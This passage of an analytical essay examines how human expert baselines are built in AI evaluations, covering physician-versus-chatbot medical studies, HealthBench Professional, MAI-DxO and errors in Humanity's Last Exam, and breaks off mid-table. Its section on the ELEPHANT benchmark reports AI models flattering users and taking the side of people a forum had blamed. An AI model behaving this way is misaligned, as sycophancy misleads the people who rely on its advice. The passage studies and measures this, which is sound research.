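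Physicians' answers on a specialist service are not always rated above an AI's, either. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of clinicians' queries to a similar service, in which evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' for 39 of 49 queries. This is weak evidence, because the evaluators were neither independent nor blinded.

A cleaner test would have the drug center answer questions from Reddit's patients and Reddit's volunteers answer the center's queries. The first part seems feasible, since K-QA's physicians answered real patients' questions with unlimited time. If ChatGPT beat the volunteers but lost to the center on the same questions, the difference would have to come from the experts and their working conditions.

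### When graders can tell which answer is the AI's

The Hannover graders were supposed to be blinded, but when asked which answers came from AI, they recognized 98.6% to 100% of ChatGPT's. They might have marked its answers down because they distrusted it. The graders in the Reddit study may also have guessed which replies were ChatGPT's, since these were about four times as long as the physicians'.

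Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, measured how much readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their ratings of it. They showed each of 1,454 American adults one question with one reply, drawn from 65 exchanges in the Reddit study. They told some participants the truth about who wrote the reply and misled the others, then asked them all to rate it from 1 to 5.

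| Actual author | Author named to the reader | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Chatbot | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| Physician | Physician | 3.22 | 2.58 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.30 |
| Chatbot | Physician | 4.19 | 3.65 |

Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a physician had written, but this belief raised the quality rating by at most a quarter of a point. The actual author made a difference of almost a full point. Physicians may be more prejudiced against AI than the public, but their prejudice would have to be many times stronger to explain the three-point gap in Hannover, and it would not explain why ChatGPT mistook insulin for a painkiller.

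Evaluators can make AI answers harder to recognize by matching their length to that of the human answers. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to answer ten patients' messages to one health care provider in about as many words as the provider had used. They also corrected the provider's typos and removed ChatGPT's suggestions to consult a provider. The 392 participants, all members of the public, knew that half the replies they saw came from a chatbot. They identified the author correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

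Nov and colleagues measured recognition and trust, but did not ask which replies were better. Repeating the Reddit study with all replies at about 52 words would help show whether length explains ChatGPT's lead. If ChatGPT still won, length could not be the reason; if it lost, much of its original lead probably came from writing more. That lead could still be fair, because a patient with bleach in their eye can use the extra instructions.

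### Hurried replies and opening questions

Ruben and colleagues also had eleven research assistants code the wording of the 65 pairs of replies for 13 features, without telling them who had written each reply. The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 and ChatGPT averaging 1.11. ChatGPT also scored higher on personalized attention and on encouraging follow-up, while the two used equal amounts of medical jargon.

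The assistants could not know how long anyone had spent on a reply, and may have assumed that short replies were rushed. Some volunteers clearly put effort into theirs. One physician told a 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta and had found a frightening life expectancy figure, "YOU are not a statistic." That reply was somewhat longer than ChatGPT's.

Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. The original 195 replies included 12 of these, too few to explain ChatGPT's win rate. Even if ChatGPT won every comparison against those 12, removing them would only lower its win rate from 78.6% to about 77%.

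Physicians seem to open with questions more often when patients pay for a conversation. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, took 100 questions from iCliniq, a website where patients pay to consult verified physicians. They used only the first reply in each exchange and report that physicians' first replies were "often a series of questions," but don't give a count. Grading such a reply as a finished answer compares the first step of a consultation with a chatbot's attempt at a complete answer. The physicians may also have had information about the patient that the public page didn't show.

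The iCliniq physicians averaged 194 words, almost four times as many as Reddit's volunteers. Payment may be part of the reason, although the questions also differed. The chatbots still wrote far more, averaging 477 words for GPT-4o and 889 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their replies were harder to read. Burns and colleagues did not assess whether the additional detail was correct or appropriate.

Their introduction also shows how easily a citation can leave out where the answers came from. It cites the Reddit study as evidence that physicians prefer chatbots' responses to those of other physicians 78% of the time, but does not mention that the other physicians were volunteers on Reddit.

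Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used r/AskDocs again to test newer models. In June 2025 they collected the 50 latest questions and, for each, the most upvoted reply from a user the forum labeled a physician. Four doctors rated these replies and answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten areas, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. At least 45% of the ratings for the Reddit replies were negative in nine of the ten areas. More than 90% of ratings were positive in nine areas for Gemini and in seven for GPT-5.

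The OMNI rubric puts forum replies at a disadvantage because an answer must cover every critical part of the question, acknowledge uncertainty and respond to the patient's feelings. The most serious flaw in each area determines the rating. A doctor's one-line reply will score badly in several areas, even if it is useful. But brevity is a better excuse for low marks on completeness than on accuracy or safety, and at least one of those two must have been among the nine.

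Cornelisse and colleagues say they included the Reddit replies as examples of publicly available answers, not as benchmarks of physician performance. They did not verify the physicians' credentials or know their specialties. Their comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to post a question on Reddit or ask Gemini, but much less so to a hospital deciding whether AI can answer messages as well as its own doctors.

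### Doctors who already know the patient

Evaluators face a different problem with messages between patients and their own doctors, because the doctor may know things that are not in the message. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between 17 oncologists in China and new and existing patients. They gave GPT-4 the patients' messages and accompanying details, but not the doctors' side of the conversation.

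GPT-4 did well when patients wanted an explanation of a symptom or test result. Three oncologists judged 97.3% of its replies fully complete, compared with 93.6% of the doctors', and found no significant difference in accuracy. It did worse when patients wanted help with a treatment decision. A panel of 20 cancer patients rated 93.3% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's.

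Bai and colleagues think missing information contributed to GPT-4's errors. Existing patients often leave out their medical history because their doctor already knows it. If a patient mentions nausea but not their chemotherapy, the oncologist will consider whether the treatment is responsible, while GPT-4 may only suggest a change of diet. GPT-4 also had no chance to ask for more information. If the evaluator uses the oncologist's reply as the reference answer, GPT-4 loses points for lacking details that the patient left out.

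Missing history probably does not explain most of the difference in trust, though. On treatment decisions, the oncologists on the panel judged 98.0% of the doctors' replies to be fully accurate, compared with 96.9% of GPT-4's, so the patients must have been responding largely to something other than the errors the oncologists found.

The two panels also disagreed about empathy. On treatment decisions, the oncologists rated GPT-4 somewhat higher than the doctors, while the patients gave the doctors a median of 4 out of 5 and GPT-4 a median of 2. Bai and colleagues suggest that patients may have struggled to find the key information in GPT-4's long replies. This explanation can't apply generally, because members of the public in Ruben and colleagues' experiment found ChatGPT's longer replies more empathetic. The patients in the cancer study also each read more than 400 of other people's consultations,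 so they may have rated some hastily.

### Is forum bluntness the right norm?

Evaluators also use forum replies as a standard for how an AI system should behave. For example, they use them to measure *sycophancy*, which means excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. Measuring it requires a standard because an evaluator can't call agreement excessive without some idea of the right amount.

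*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes that idea largely from human replies. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures how far a reply protects the user's self-image. One part has 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from earlier research. GPT-4o checked the human answers and those of eight AI models for four behaviors.

| Behavior | Human answers | AI answers (average) |
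|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 22% | 76% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not a change to the situation | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 90% |

The other part uses r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post supplies the verdict. When that comment blamed the poster, the AI models took the poster's side 42% of the time on average. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. A Reddit user replied that visitors are supposed to take their trash with them, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable."

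The models are from 2025 or earlier, but a model of any age can look less sycophantic on this measure by being harsher, unless the evaluator reports both kinds of error, as Cheng and colleagues do. When it had to give a one-word verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash sided with only 18% of the people Reddit had blamed, the lowest share of any model tested, but it also blamed 47% of the people Reddit had cleared.

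Most people would probably agree with Reddit about the trash, but other examples are less clear. One person wrote that their boyfriend had started vaping and that they no longer believed him. The human answer began "End it" and called his stealing the person's medication a deal breaker. GPT-4o recommended open communication and professional help, which ELEPHANT counts as sycophantic because it avoids more decisive action. The person who answered may have been right, but they had heard only one side and would not have to live with the consequences. A close friend or a therapist might well have started with GPT-4o's suggestions.

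Blunt people are willing to tell others they are wrong and don't worry about how they will take it. Advice often requires that willingness, but the lack of concern may just be how strangers talk to each other online. ELEPHANT's measures mix the two. Siding with someone who left trash in a tree is a failure to tell them they are wrong. Hedged language may only be politeness, since "you might want to apologize" still makes it clear who was at fault.

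Cheng and colleagues call Reddit's verdicts an "imperfect proxy" and do not treat the human answers to the advice questions as ground truth. They note that some critics find Reddit users too harsh, while earlier research found that r/AmITheAsshole finds a disproportionate number of people not at fault. They also say that advice between strangers may not represent advice in close relationships. In the preference datasets they examined, which developers use to train models, the preferred answers contained more reassurance and indirect language than the rejected ones. People may value some of what forum replies leave out, although they can also prefer advice that is bad for them.

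A later version of ELEPHANT relies less on Reddit's verdicts. It presents the same conflict from both sides and counts the model as morally sycophantic if it tells each person that they are not at fault. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on four recent models through both the developer interface and the consumer apps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both people they were not at fault in 82% of conflicts through the developer interface but only 43% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24 points higher in the app. An AI system's answers therefore also depend on how people access it, and results from the developer interface may not apply to the chatbot that most people use.

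The two-sided test also has a weakness, because the model must answer that the person is either at fault or not. In one version of a pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Excusing both seems reasonable, but the test counts that as sycophancy. Klem and Peters themselves warn that Reddit's verdicts are not objective moral truth and that reassurance can be appropriate empathy.

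Evaluators could instead judge replies by their effects on the people who receive them. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 paper in which Cheng and several of the same colleagues report that sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and promotes dependence. With such evidence, evaluators can show that a reply flatters too much without assuming that a Reddit user would have struck the right balance.

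## Time, tools and effort when experts write answers for a test

Researchers can remove the handicaps of Reddit's volunteers by commissioning answers from experts and giving them more time and better tools. If AI still does better, the forum's conditions can't explain the result. But experts who write for a study also work under particular conditions, so their answers may differ from what they would write on an ordinary working day and from the best they could write.

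### Usual, commissioned and best-case performance

A hospital deciding whether AI should draft replies to patients' messages could compare the AI's drafts with the replies its doctors wrote between appointments last month. Those replies show the doctors' *usual* performance. If the AI's drafts are better, using them would probably give patients better replies than they get now, even if the doctors could have improved theirs with more time. The lawyers in the first Vals AI report, who thought they were handling routine client requests, also showed their usual performance.

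The hospital could instead pay doctors to answer a set of test messages. This *commissioned* performance can be better or worse than usual. Doctors who know that a colleague will grade them may take more care, but they may also hurry because no patient is waiting for their answers. If the AI wins, it wrote better answers to those messages than those doctors did under those conditions. The result is weak evidence about the doctors' everyday replies unless the conditions were similar.

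*Best-case* performance is what experts can do with colleagues, full records and as much time as they need. It is expensive to measure, but only a comparison with it would support the claim that AI has overtaken the medical profession. K-QA's well-resourced physicians came fairly close to best-case performance for written questions, but they could not examine the patient or call back the next day.

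### Answers written in about a minute

Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions from German patients about weight-loss surgery. Two specialists answered them, and so did GPT-4o. When 189 patients compared the answers without knowing who had written them, 64.9% preferred GPT-4o's and 18.5% the specialists'.

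The specialists also timed themselves and rated each question's difficulty. The patients' ratings in the table are out of 5.

| Difficulty | Questions | Specialists' time | Specialists' length | Completeness: specialists / GPT-4o | Empathy: specialists / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97 | 54 seconds | 162 characters | 3.3 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 4.0 |
| Medium | 90 | 82 seconds | 282 characters | 3.5 / 4.6 | 3.3 / 4.1 |
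| Hard | 13 | 126 seconds | 345 characters | 3.6 / 4.6 | 3.3 / 4.1 |

Vedder and colleagues report an average time of 87 seconds for the specialists, but that figure gives the three difficulty levels equal weight, and only 13 questions were hard. Weighted by the number of questions at each level, the average is about 71 seconds.

The specialists spent more than twice as long on hard questions as on easy ones and wrote about twice as much. Patients found the longer answers more complete and more empathetic. GPT-4o's ratings barely changed, so its lead on completeness shrank from 1.2 points to 1.0. This fits the idea that experts write better answers when they put in more effort.

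It is weak evidence, though, because the questions differ in other ways. "How much should I drink every day?" needs a number, while a question from a patient with a gastric bypass who wants to fast for Ramadan needs an explanation. An expert who tried equally hard at both would still write more for the second. The improvement also appears only in the patients' ratings. Another specialist, who graded the answers blind, gave top marks for overall quality to 61.9% of the specialists' answers to easy questions and 61.1% of their answers to medium ones.

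That grader found the specialists and GPT-4o similarly accurate, and corrected 9 of the specialists' answers and 13 of GPT-4o's. One of GPT-4o's answers left out information the patient needed to stay safe. The specialists' one-minute answers seem to have lost mainly because patients found them incomplete and a bit cold. To isolate the effect of effort, researchers could randomly give experts one minute for some questions and ten minutes for others.

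### Specialists with no time limit

OpenAI removed the time limit in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark it released in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical professionals. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, had physicians with the relevant specialty answer every task, with web access and as much time as they wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores, out of 100:

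| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher inside the clinical product, which includes a medical literature search. Without the product, its lead over the physicians was less than half that, at 4.4 points. Tools and working conditions evidently matter for AI systems too, so describing the comparison as "AI against doctors" leaves out relevant information about both sides.

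Each task is a conversation between a physician and the chatbot, and the system under test has to write the next reply (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. They favored tasks that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, making such tasks about 3.5 times as common as in the candidate pool. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail.

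This selection should have helped the physicians. If a teacher builds an exam from questions that one student got wrong, that student will do badly, but a classmate will struggle only where the two share weaknesses. But the tasks are all things that clinicians ask a chatbot to do, such as making a table of the foods that a particular diet permits. A chatbot can produce that in seconds, while a specialist with unlimited time may not want to spend an hour on it. The tasks are also unusually hard, so 43.7 shouldn't be read as a grade for physicians' ordinary work.

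Three or more physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each task over three phases. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, checked 1,135 of these criteria against clinical guidelines, using a language model and some manual verification. It set aside 150 that concerned matters such as formatting or asking for context. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985, or about 89%, and contradicted 28. A physician who followed the guidelines could lose points on those 28, but they are too few to explain a 15-point deficit unless they carry unusual weight. The 150 non-medical criteria might matter more, since a good specialist may have little practice at writing answers in the style of a chatbot.

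The score for each task is the points an answer earns divided by the positive points available. OpenAI then deducts points for long answers. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes the deduction as starting at 2,000 characters, about 300 words. At the rate the paper uses, each further 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 2.9 points. If the specialists wrote as briefly as physicians in other studies, the deduction helped them, and their deficit was larger before it was applied.

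Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who built a rival system at a company called TietAI, found that its scores depended on how the answers were graded. When they cut the answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, the length penalty shrank by about 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1. The shorter answers therefore seem to have lost about 3.6 points' worth of content. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead of GPT-5.4, the same cut lowered the score by 1.9 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco worry that a length penalty can discourage useful caveats and references as well as padding.

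Their system reached 62.7, 19 points above the physicians, but they had tested many versions on the same benchmark and adjusted it to score well. Physicians would presumably improve too if they could see their scores and try again.

The 4.4-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the physicians could be due to chance. OpenAI published no confidence intervals, but Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points for their own system's score. If the other scores are similarly uncertain, the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to about 3.3 points. The product's 15.3-point lead is more than four times that.

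The way an evaluator presents the question can change a score by more than 4.4 points. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the physician asks a follow-up question. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 5.0 to 6.3 points higher, depending on the grader, when given the whole conversation than when given only the last message. OpenAI has not documented whether it gave ChatGPT for Clinicians the whole conversation or only the last message.

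"Unlimited time" also describes only how long the physicians were allowed to take. A specialist may have stopped after ten minutes, particularly if paid per answer. Without a group of similar physicians who had a time limit, we can't tell from the 43.7 how much the extra time helped.

### A second panel of physicians as graders

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, describes a test in which physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel considered accuracy, communication, completeness, whether the reply followed instructions, and how much it helped with a health decision. It rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that ChatGPT's free users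 get, above those from the physicians.

This result is useful because OpenAI describes the conversations as representative, and because the panel didn't judge replies by whether they matched a reference answer. However, OpenAI does not describe the panel as blinded or report how long the physicians spent on their replies.

The panel may also have shared OpenAI's idea of a good reply. OpenAI works with a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback on over 700,000 example responses helps shape how ChatGPT answers. If the panel came from that network, its members would have been grading ChatGPT partly on habits that they or their colleagues had encouraged. Those habits may well be good, but physicians outside the network would be more convincing graders.

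GPT-5.5 Instant also had fewer of the failures that the panel looked for, such as missing warning signs, ignoring the local health system, or not asking for needed information. The difference in asking for information is surprising, because physicians on the paid website iCliniq often began with a series of questions. Physicians may ask less when their answers are commissioned because they know that no patient will write back.

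### Generalists with and without textbooks

Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO, its diagnostic system, come closest to showing what happens when physicians get better tools. In these tests, a physician or the AI system diagnoses a simulated patient step by step, asking questions and ordering medical tests before naming a disease. The hardest cases come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

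In the first version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of these cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting, while generalist physicians averaged 20%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 American and British generalists could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists.

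Microsoft published a new version in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives results for physicians with and without textbooks and internet search.

| Cases | Physicians without references | Physicians with references | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases, 2025 | 20% | | 80% to 85.5% |
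| Very hard journal cases, 2026 | 22% | 36% | 83% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases in the 2026 study, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Physicians' 36% accuracy with reference materials is better compared with the 22% from the 2026 study than with the 20% from the 2025 study. The two studies may have differed in which physicians took part, which cases they saw and how hard they tried. The comparison within the 2026 study has the same weakness unless the researchers assigned physicians to the two conditions at random. An internet search could also turn up the published case itself, unless the researchers prevented it. The 14-point rise is therefore only suggestive. If it is accurate, reference materials closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap.

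The choice of cases seems to have mattered almost as much. MAI-DxO did about equally well on the journal cases and the emergency cases, but physicians did 11 points better on the emergency cases than on the journal cases with references. Reporting only the journal cases would exaggerate how far generalists trail AI in more typical work.

Hospitals usually give cases like the journal's to specialists or teams, and the comparison included neither, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes MAI-DxO as a virtual panel of physicians who work on the case together, while the generalists it was compared with worked alone. This difference probably isn't the main reason the AI won, since Сизов adds that much of the system's improvement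 came from stronger underlying models.

### Would slower, better-equipped experts catch up?

More time and a search engine would probably narrow the gap between experts and AI on written questions without closing it. Some researchers and doctors go further, responding to results like these by arguing that experts would match AI if they had enough time and proper resources. Physicians do appear to do better with reference books, and patients rated the weight-loss surgeons' answers higher when the surgeons took longer. But physicians with no time limit still scored well below ChatGPT for Clinicians, and generalists with textbooks still missed most of the journal's cases.

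The argument is stronger when it comes to resources that nobody has tested. One is teamwork. If each generalist with reference materials has a 36% chance of finding the diagnosis, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of four finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁴ = 83%

which happens to equal MAI-DxO's score. A real team of four would do worse, because a case that defeats one doctor often defeats the others, and because the doctor with the right answer still has to persuade the rest. Specialists might do better than generalists, though. Microsoft could find out by giving the same cases to teams.

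Experts answering a simulated medical case also can't examine the patient. In practice, a doctor can press on a painful abdomen or notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. In a simulated case, these observations are already written down, which removes part of the expert's job and leaves the part that language models do best.

A test that asks for a single written answer also can't show how well a doctor uses a second visit. When a problem is probably minor, doctors often wait a few days to see if it goes away. "Come back on Thursday if it still hurts" can be excellent care but look incomplete to a grader who sees only that reply.

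Doctors might not outperform AI systems even if researchers restored these missing parts, since AI systems could also use follow-up visits and test results. Some newer tests give AI systems more of the working environment. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* describes, has 100 tasks in which the system must find information in simulated patient records, act on it and document what it did. A group of physicians working on the same records would provide an informative baseline.

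One study comes closer to real practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency department cases, at three points between arrival and hospital admission. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, and physicians in 55%. The model was a preview version of o1, now long out of date. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* notes that the model used only written records. Emergency staff had already decided what to ask patients and what to write down, so the model benefited from their work.

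That study also matters because the model's developer didn't run it. OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI, and each chose the tasks, the physicians' working conditions and the scoring method for its own comparison. Such choices include whether doctors can phone a colleague, whether long answers lose points and which model does the grading. Even an honest company has little reason to keep looking for problems once its product is ahead. OpenAI did make some choices that hurt its own models, such as selecting tasks they found difficult, and it released the benchmark's data. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that the official grader is GPT-5.4, the same model that wrote the winning answers, and they cite research showing that automated graders can favor their own model family. They ask OpenAI to publish each system's individual answers so that others can grade them again. They have an interest too, because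 they make a competing product, but the request is reasonable.

The independent study found that the AI led by 12 points, while Microsoft found a 33-point lead on emergency cases. The results aren't directly comparable, because the cases and scoring differed and the independent study used a much older model. Still, the AI was ahead in both studies, so the developers' interests are unlikely to explain the whole advantage. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

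Barring physicians from using AI makes their baseline easier to interpret but less like usual practice. The Decoder cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72% of US doctors said they use AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. A hospital deciding what to buy may care less about whether AI outperforms a doctor working without it than about whether a doctor using AI outperforms either alone.

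### What to report about a human baseline

Readers can tell which kind of expert performance a study measured only if its authors describe the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for AI developers' evaluations of chemical and biological risks, but its requirements for human baselines would suit medicine and law just as well. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
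- which resources they could use during the test
- how their test differed from the AI system's
- how well they did, with a reason if the statistic is neither an average nor the one used for the AI system

Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference.

For open-ended answers, it would help to report how long the experts actually spent, how they were paid, and whether they worked alone. Researchers should also report what the experts knew about the grading, because a specialist who knows a grader will deduct points for a missing caveat will write differently from one who imagines a busy colleague reading the reply. Publishing the experts' answers would let other researchers check the grading and measure the answers' length.

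Few evaluations report this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that developers included many details inconsistently and left a few out altogether.

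A few of these details could change what HealthBench Professional's 43.7 means. If the specialists typically spent five minutes on a task and didn't know how graders would score it, the score reflects hurried commissioned work, and better conditions might raise it a good deal. If they spent two hours and checked each other's answers, the score is close to the best specialists can do with a written question, and ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead is much more impressive.

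## Scientific questions, where evidence can overrule the expert

Anyone who doubts a scientific reference answer can check it without relying on another expert's opinion. A chemist can repeat a calculation or look up a measurement, and a mathematician can search a proof for gaps. If the answer turns out to be wrong, it should be rejected even if a leading expert wrote it. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of a scientific answer key is wrong, which nobody could do for the question of whether the shop owner should move out.

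This kind of checking is limited because papers contradict one another, some of what scientists know is never published, and verifying one hard answer can take a specialist hours. Researchers ran into all three problems when they audited Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of AI systems.

### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions and competed for shares of a $500,000 prize pool (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each question has a short exact answer or a list of options, but the answer key still comes from individual experts.

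Contributors first had to try each question on several leading AI models, and questions that the models answered correctly were rejected. After about 70,000 attempts, 13,000 questions remained. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these and suggested changes, and the organizers made the final selection with help from additional reviewers. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution to a question if that would take more than five minutes.

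Keeping only the questions that AI models fail raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. If the models correctly answer 85% of the other 950, about 142 of those are kept. Nearly all of the 50 are kept too, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The share of wrong reference answers rises from 5% to about 26% before any reviewer sees the questions, and five minutes is not long to find the errors.

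### Three estimates of the error rate

In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse concluded from published literature that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

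Phan and colleagues reply with audits of their own. They had students from leading American universities solve samples of questions in full. The auditors, the question's author and the organizers then reviewed each disputed answer until they reached a consensus. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the exam's answers, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting reviewer were enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

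Phan and colleagues give several reasons not to trust a lone reviewer. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a paper that fully supports it will be too strict. Other answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and may not appear in any paper.

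The first two reasons are good, but the third is a problem for the exam as well as for FutureHouse. If the only evidence for an answer is its author's unpublished experience, outsiders have to take the author's word for it, much as they would with a lawyer's advice. The drop from 25% to 18%, which is still nearly one answer in five, is also hard to interpret. Discussion may have corrected hasty reviewers, or authors may have been good at defending their answers.

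Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation separately, while several AI models attempted each question eight times. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and Alibaba's experts chose the final version.

| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
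|---|---|---|
| Valid as written | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% in the middle row includes many questions where only the author's explanation was corrected, which has no effect on an AI system's score, so it is not the share of wrong answers. Test results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only questions changed in this way and 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If its other results stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of that exam. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. Some of those changes only repaired notation in the question, so fewer than 26% of the answers were definitely wrong, though the uncertain group probably contains more wrong answers.

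The checkers could reach a verdict more often in some fields than in others. Among questions that did not pass the first stage, they judged about 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided. The undecided physics questions are still questions of fact, and a physicist from the right specialty might have settled many of them, but the audit had a limited pool of experts for 2,500 questions.

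### A question with two defensible answers

Some of the errors were clear. One reference answer in mathematics was a formula that failed when the checkers tried small numbers. A medical one placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the wrong part of the brainstem.

A question about *speculative decoding*, a method for making language models faster, is less straightforward. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a larger "target" model checks them. If the draft model gives a token t the probability q(t) and the target model gives it p(t), the target accepts it with probability

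min(1, p(t) / q(t))

The acceptance rate, averaged over the draft model's possible proposals, is the sum over all tokens of the smaller of p(t) and q(t). For example, if the draft model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the target model gives each 50%, the acceptance rate is 50% + 40%, or 90%.

The exam question is what acceptance rate a programmer should expect when testing the method with the same model in both roles. The answer in the original key was "less than 1". Its author reasoned that a graphics chip uses one routine to generate tokens one at a time and another to check several at once. The two routines round numbers differently, so the probabilities don't quite match.

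Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. If the two models are identical, p(t) equals q(t) for every token, so the target accepts them all. They think the original answer confuses the algorithm with the hardware that runs it.

Their algebra is right, but so is the author's point about hardware. If rounding turns the target's 60% and 40% into 59.99% and 40.01%, the acceptance rate is 99.99%. A measurement on a real chip could therefore support the author's answer, even though a proof supports theirs. The question is at fault because it didn't state whether to ignore rounding. Zhai and colleagues instead recorded the answer as incorrect, so an AI system that accounts for rounding could now lose a point it used to win. The evidence settled the technical disagreement, but the evaluator still had to decide what the question meant.

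### Why errors matter more as scores rise

In early 2025, the best AI system scored about 8% on the exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 15% of the reference answers are wrong and a system never gives those wrong answers, the errors could account for up to 15 of the points it loses. That is about a sixth of the 92 points the early system lost, but more than half of the 26 that Claude Fable 5.2 lost.

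Zhai and colleagues measured the effect on older models. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
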